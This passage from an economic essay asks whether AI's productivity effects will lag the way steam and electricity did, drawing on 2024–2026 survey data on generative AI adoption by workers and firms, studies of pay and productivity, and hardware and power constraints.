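Major technologies seem to have spread faster over time. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked only after 1850, at least 80 years later. Electrification took about 40 years. Computers took about 25, counting from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 to the rise in American productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and newer ones sooner.

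Three technologies are too few to establish a trend, and the length of each lag depends on when the count begins. Counting from the early 1950s, when companies were already buying computers, would make the computer lag about as long as the electric one. Comin and Hobijn measured when a technology arrived in a country, which can happen long before it raises output much. Still, their larger sample makes it hard to argue that the lag is fixed at forty years. If AI continued the sequence of 80, 40 and 25 years, its lag would be perhaps 10 to 15 years, close to Davidson's estimate for deployment.

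### Chips, memory and power

A company can copy a model's files cheaply, but every working copy needs chips, memory and electricity, so someone still has to build data centres. Customers can then rent AI from a distant data centre, whereas many early electric factories had to generate their own power.

Davidson expected the supply of chips to be the main limit on how many AIs people could run. In 2023, a suitable chip rented for about $1 an hour, and by a standard estimate ten of them matched the computing power of a human brain, so a human-level AI might cost about $10 an hour. Davidson added that heavy demand could raise this price. If one chip could do an engineer's job, firms would bid up its rent towards an engineer's pay until manufacturers made enough chips.

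Memory limits how much information each copy of a model can use in its job. To use a long history, the model has to keep a working record of all of it, and Amodei said that fitting these records into the chips' memory was a difficult engineering problem. An AI worker that draws on six months of emails therefore needs more hardware than a chatbot that answers one question.

A large AI workforce would need a lot of hardware and power, even on generous assumptions. Suppose each AI worker needs just one $30,000 chip, as in Shulman's example, and one kilowatt of power including cooling. A hundred million AI workers would then need $3 trillion worth of chips and 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average American electricity use. More efficient software could reduce both figures overnight, but new power stations and chip factories take years to build.

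Developers also have to order computing power before they know how quickly customers will adopt AI. Amodei said in February that data centres take a year or two to build. Two more years of tenfold annual growth would take Anthropic's annualized revenue from $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. He chose to buy enough to support hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. A developer that expects slow adoption can therefore slow it further, by ordering too few chips to meet demand if it is higher than expected.

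## Does the fast uptake of chatbots show that the lag has gone?

Chatbots reached a large share of the population within a few years, much sooner than electric power or personal computers did. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported a common view that the speed at which the public adopts a technology predicts its economic impact, which implies that AI should affect output sooner too. That argument concerns today's AI in firms that people run. How quickly people tried ChatGPT poorly predicts how quickly owners would let an AI manage their company.

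### Faster than the personal computer

The most careful comparison with earlier technologies comes from a series of American surveys on generative AI, which produces text, code or images. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 10,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They copied the wording of a government survey that first asked workers in 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. In 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, 25 percent of workers used a computer at work. In 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, 27 percent used generative AI at work.

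At work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC. But the 1984 question covered any computer, including terminals for mainframes that companies had owned for years, so the comparison probably overstates how fast the PC spread. Generative AI had a clearer lead when home use was included. About 39 percent of adults used it for some purpose, while the internet had reached 20 percent after two years and the PC 20 percent after three.

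The lead at work has since grown. Generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time PCs took, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which carries the same economists' newer surveys. In August 2026, 60.8 percent of working-age Americans used it. Worldwide, OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion by December, over 100 million of them paying.

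### Users and hours

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the comparison with the PC ignores how many hours people use each technology and how expensive a PC was next to a chatbot, which costs little or nothing. Depending on the measure, they argued, generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC. A high price deters casual users. A family that bought a computer in 1984 presumably meant to use it, whereas anyone who opens a free chatbot once can count as a user.

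Bick and colleagues also mentioned the difference in cost, and their figures on intensity of use support the criticism. Of the people who used generative AI for work in 2024, only 34 percent had used it every working day of the previous week, and 14 percent had not used it that week. On the days they used it, about a fifth spent less than 15 minutes and about a third spent an hour or more.

Use has deepened slowly since then. The table combines the August 2024 survey with trends from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, May 2026 results reported in Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026), and the tracker's latest results. The last row is the time saved divided by the time spent.

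| | Second half of 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 28% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Minutes saved per hour of use | 23 | 21 | 24 |

In August, use at work fell back to about its November 2025 level of 40.7 percent. One survey is not enough to establish a decline, since the people who answer in August may differ from those who answer in May. The models improved enormously over these two years, yet workers still reported saving only 20 to 25 minutes for each hour of use (last row). Nearly all the growth in time saved came from people using AI more. But people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken them without help, so the true saving per hour of use may have changed more than their answers did.

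Even measured by work hours, AI has spread faster than electric power. Electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factory power after about 18 years, while generative AI reached a similar share of American work hours within two to four years. The two shares measure different things, since an hour in which someone consults a chatbot is hardly comparable to an hour of a loom running on electricity. Even so, the early phase seems to be several times shorter for AI, but in factories the phase that took longest to produce gains came afterwards.

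### From employees to firms

Employees can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, so surveys of firms give lower figures. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent at first to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

The Bureau then changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The trend is most reliable between the two changes, when use rose from 17.3 percent of firms in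 mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Under the new wording, the figure for the two weeks to November 1 was 25.0 percent.

Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share expecting to use it within six months at 20 to 23 percent between December and May. Actual use was slightly above that by October, which suggests that adoption rose steadily.

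Other surveys find far more use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms and found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure comes from an index of corporate spending through the payments company Ramp, whose customers may be unlike other firms.

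Much of the gap arises because most American businesses are tiny, and the Census Bureau's headline figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a hospital. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Willison's chart shows that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October.

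Limited use within firms is harder to dismiss as evidence of a lag. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* personally used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

### Pay, hours and productivity

The most detailed study of how workers fare after adopting chatbots comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect early, including software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The economists linked these answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

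They found no effect on pay or recorded hours up to December 2024, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily, among people who reported large time savings, or at workplaces that had invested in the tools. No occupation, including software development, showed a significant effect.

Work was changing, however. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied a company chatbot and trained their staff, 28 percent of workers used chatbots daily, compared with about 7 percent where employers did none of these things. In workplaces with some such initiative, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Most users who saved time spent it on other work. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as the trough of a productivity J-curve.

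That reading is plausible but untested. The Danish data on firms' revenue stopped in 2022, so the study could not measure productivity. If a worker produced 10 percent more for the same salary, the study would not detect the gain. The data also end before coding agents came into wide use.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues did measure productivity, in a 2025 study of American manufacturing that used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Plants that adopted industrial AI became less productive in the short run, with the losses concentrated in older businesses, while earlier adopters that survived grew faster later. This is much better evidence for a J-curve, and the older businesses had trouble similar to that of steam-era factories. But the study covered AI that ran machines and inspected parts before ChatGPT existed, and plants had to change their core production to use it. A chatbot that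 drafts emails may cause a smaller initial loss and a smaller later gain.

Newer studies have mostly found little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* surveyed executives from November 2025 to January 2026, and about nine in ten reported that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or 2.25 percent in the United States. Both figures amount to less than 1 percent a year. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear link between AI adoption and changes in employment.

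Tabarrok takes similar comfort from the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. But most of those firms did not use AI, which makes the figure less reassuring. The remaining 4.3 percent could be nearly a quarter of the firms that used AI, and they were about evenly split between adding and cutting jobs.

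### The national figures

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range over the past two years. Optimists have pointed to the period from late 2022 to mid-2025, when productivity grew by 2.16 percent a year, up from 1.43 percent in 2015–2019, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The article also cites an estimate by St. Louis Fed researchers that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.3 percent in total since ChatGPT's release. The faster growth added roughly 2 percent over that period, so AI could account for most of it if workers turned all the time they reported saving into extra output, though some probably took breaks instead. Growth has not picked up since, although people use AI more.

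The national figures are unlikely to settle the question yet. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the time that workers reported saving rose by about half a percent of all work hours, or around 0.3 percent a year. Ordinary economic swings and data revisions can easily hide an effect of that size. Growth would also look normal under each of three explanations. Firms may still be learning where to use AI, so that the gains have barely begun. There may be a J-curve, in which gains are already arriving but training and redesign cancel them out. An extra seven minutes a week per worker spent learning the tools would be enough to offset a year's gain. Or AI's effect may simply be small, perhaps because today's models lack the capabilities that Patel thinks are missing.

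### Where use is already deep

Averages also hide large differences between workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). More than half of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. Another 9 percent said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half, according to Equitable Growth's 2026 column on the findings.

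Computer work is among the exceptions, along with management, business and finance. In early May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software, used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50 to 60 percent. The St. Louis Fed's earlier analysis, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, found that workers in information services used generative AI for 14 percent of their work hours and saved 2.6 percent of their work hours. In leisure and accommodation, the figures were 2.3 percent and 0.6 percent. Information services workers saved about 11 minutes per hour of use, compared with 16 in leisure and accommodation, so workers may start with the tasks where AI helps most.

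That analysis dates from February 2025, and coding has changed a lot since then. Amodei's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic at least tripled in six months and is far above anything in the general surveys. It is one chief executive's guess about a company unusually eager to use AI. Still, if the lag were as fixed as it was with electrification, even the most eager software firms should not see their gains grow that quickly.

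Bonney and colleagues found a further sign that reorganization matters. Firms that used AI in more functions, and that invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report cutting jobs. Once the economists accounted for both, the use of AI in workers' individual tasks was not significantly linked to job cuts. The direction of causation is uncertain, because firms already planning cuts may have bought AI to help. But the pattern resembles the difference between group drive and unit drive.

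### Light bulb or dynamo?

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is most like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The answer would help distinguish a small effect from a large one that has yet to arrive. The light bulb made work easier wherever people installed it, but the gains stopped once every workplace had one. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology that brought new gains with each round of change. The microscope made research itself more productive, which can raise growth for even longer.

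Suppose AI makes workers 5 percent more productive and takes ten years to reach all of them. Productivity growth would be about half a percentage point higher each year for a decade and then return to normal. With a technology like the dynamo, growth would look the same at first but would stay high after everyone had the technology, because firms would still be finding better ways to use it.

The economists classify a technology as a dynamo if it is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further innovations. They classify it as a microscope if sources such as patents and companies' earnings calls show signs that it is making research more efficient. They conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both, but they had only early evidence of productivity gains. They also warn that firms have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

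The evidence from 2026 is mixed on this test. The models have kept improving, but the time saved has held steady at 20 to 25 minutes per hour of use. That looks more like a light bulb, since a dynamo should save more as people reorganize around it. The new tasks in Danish workplaces and the job cuts at firms that changed their operations look more like the early stages of a dynamo. The clearest evidence would come from firms where nearly everyone already uses AI. If their output per hour keeps rising faster than that of similar firms for years after use has levelled off, reorganization is probably raising productivity. This effect should appear first at software companies.
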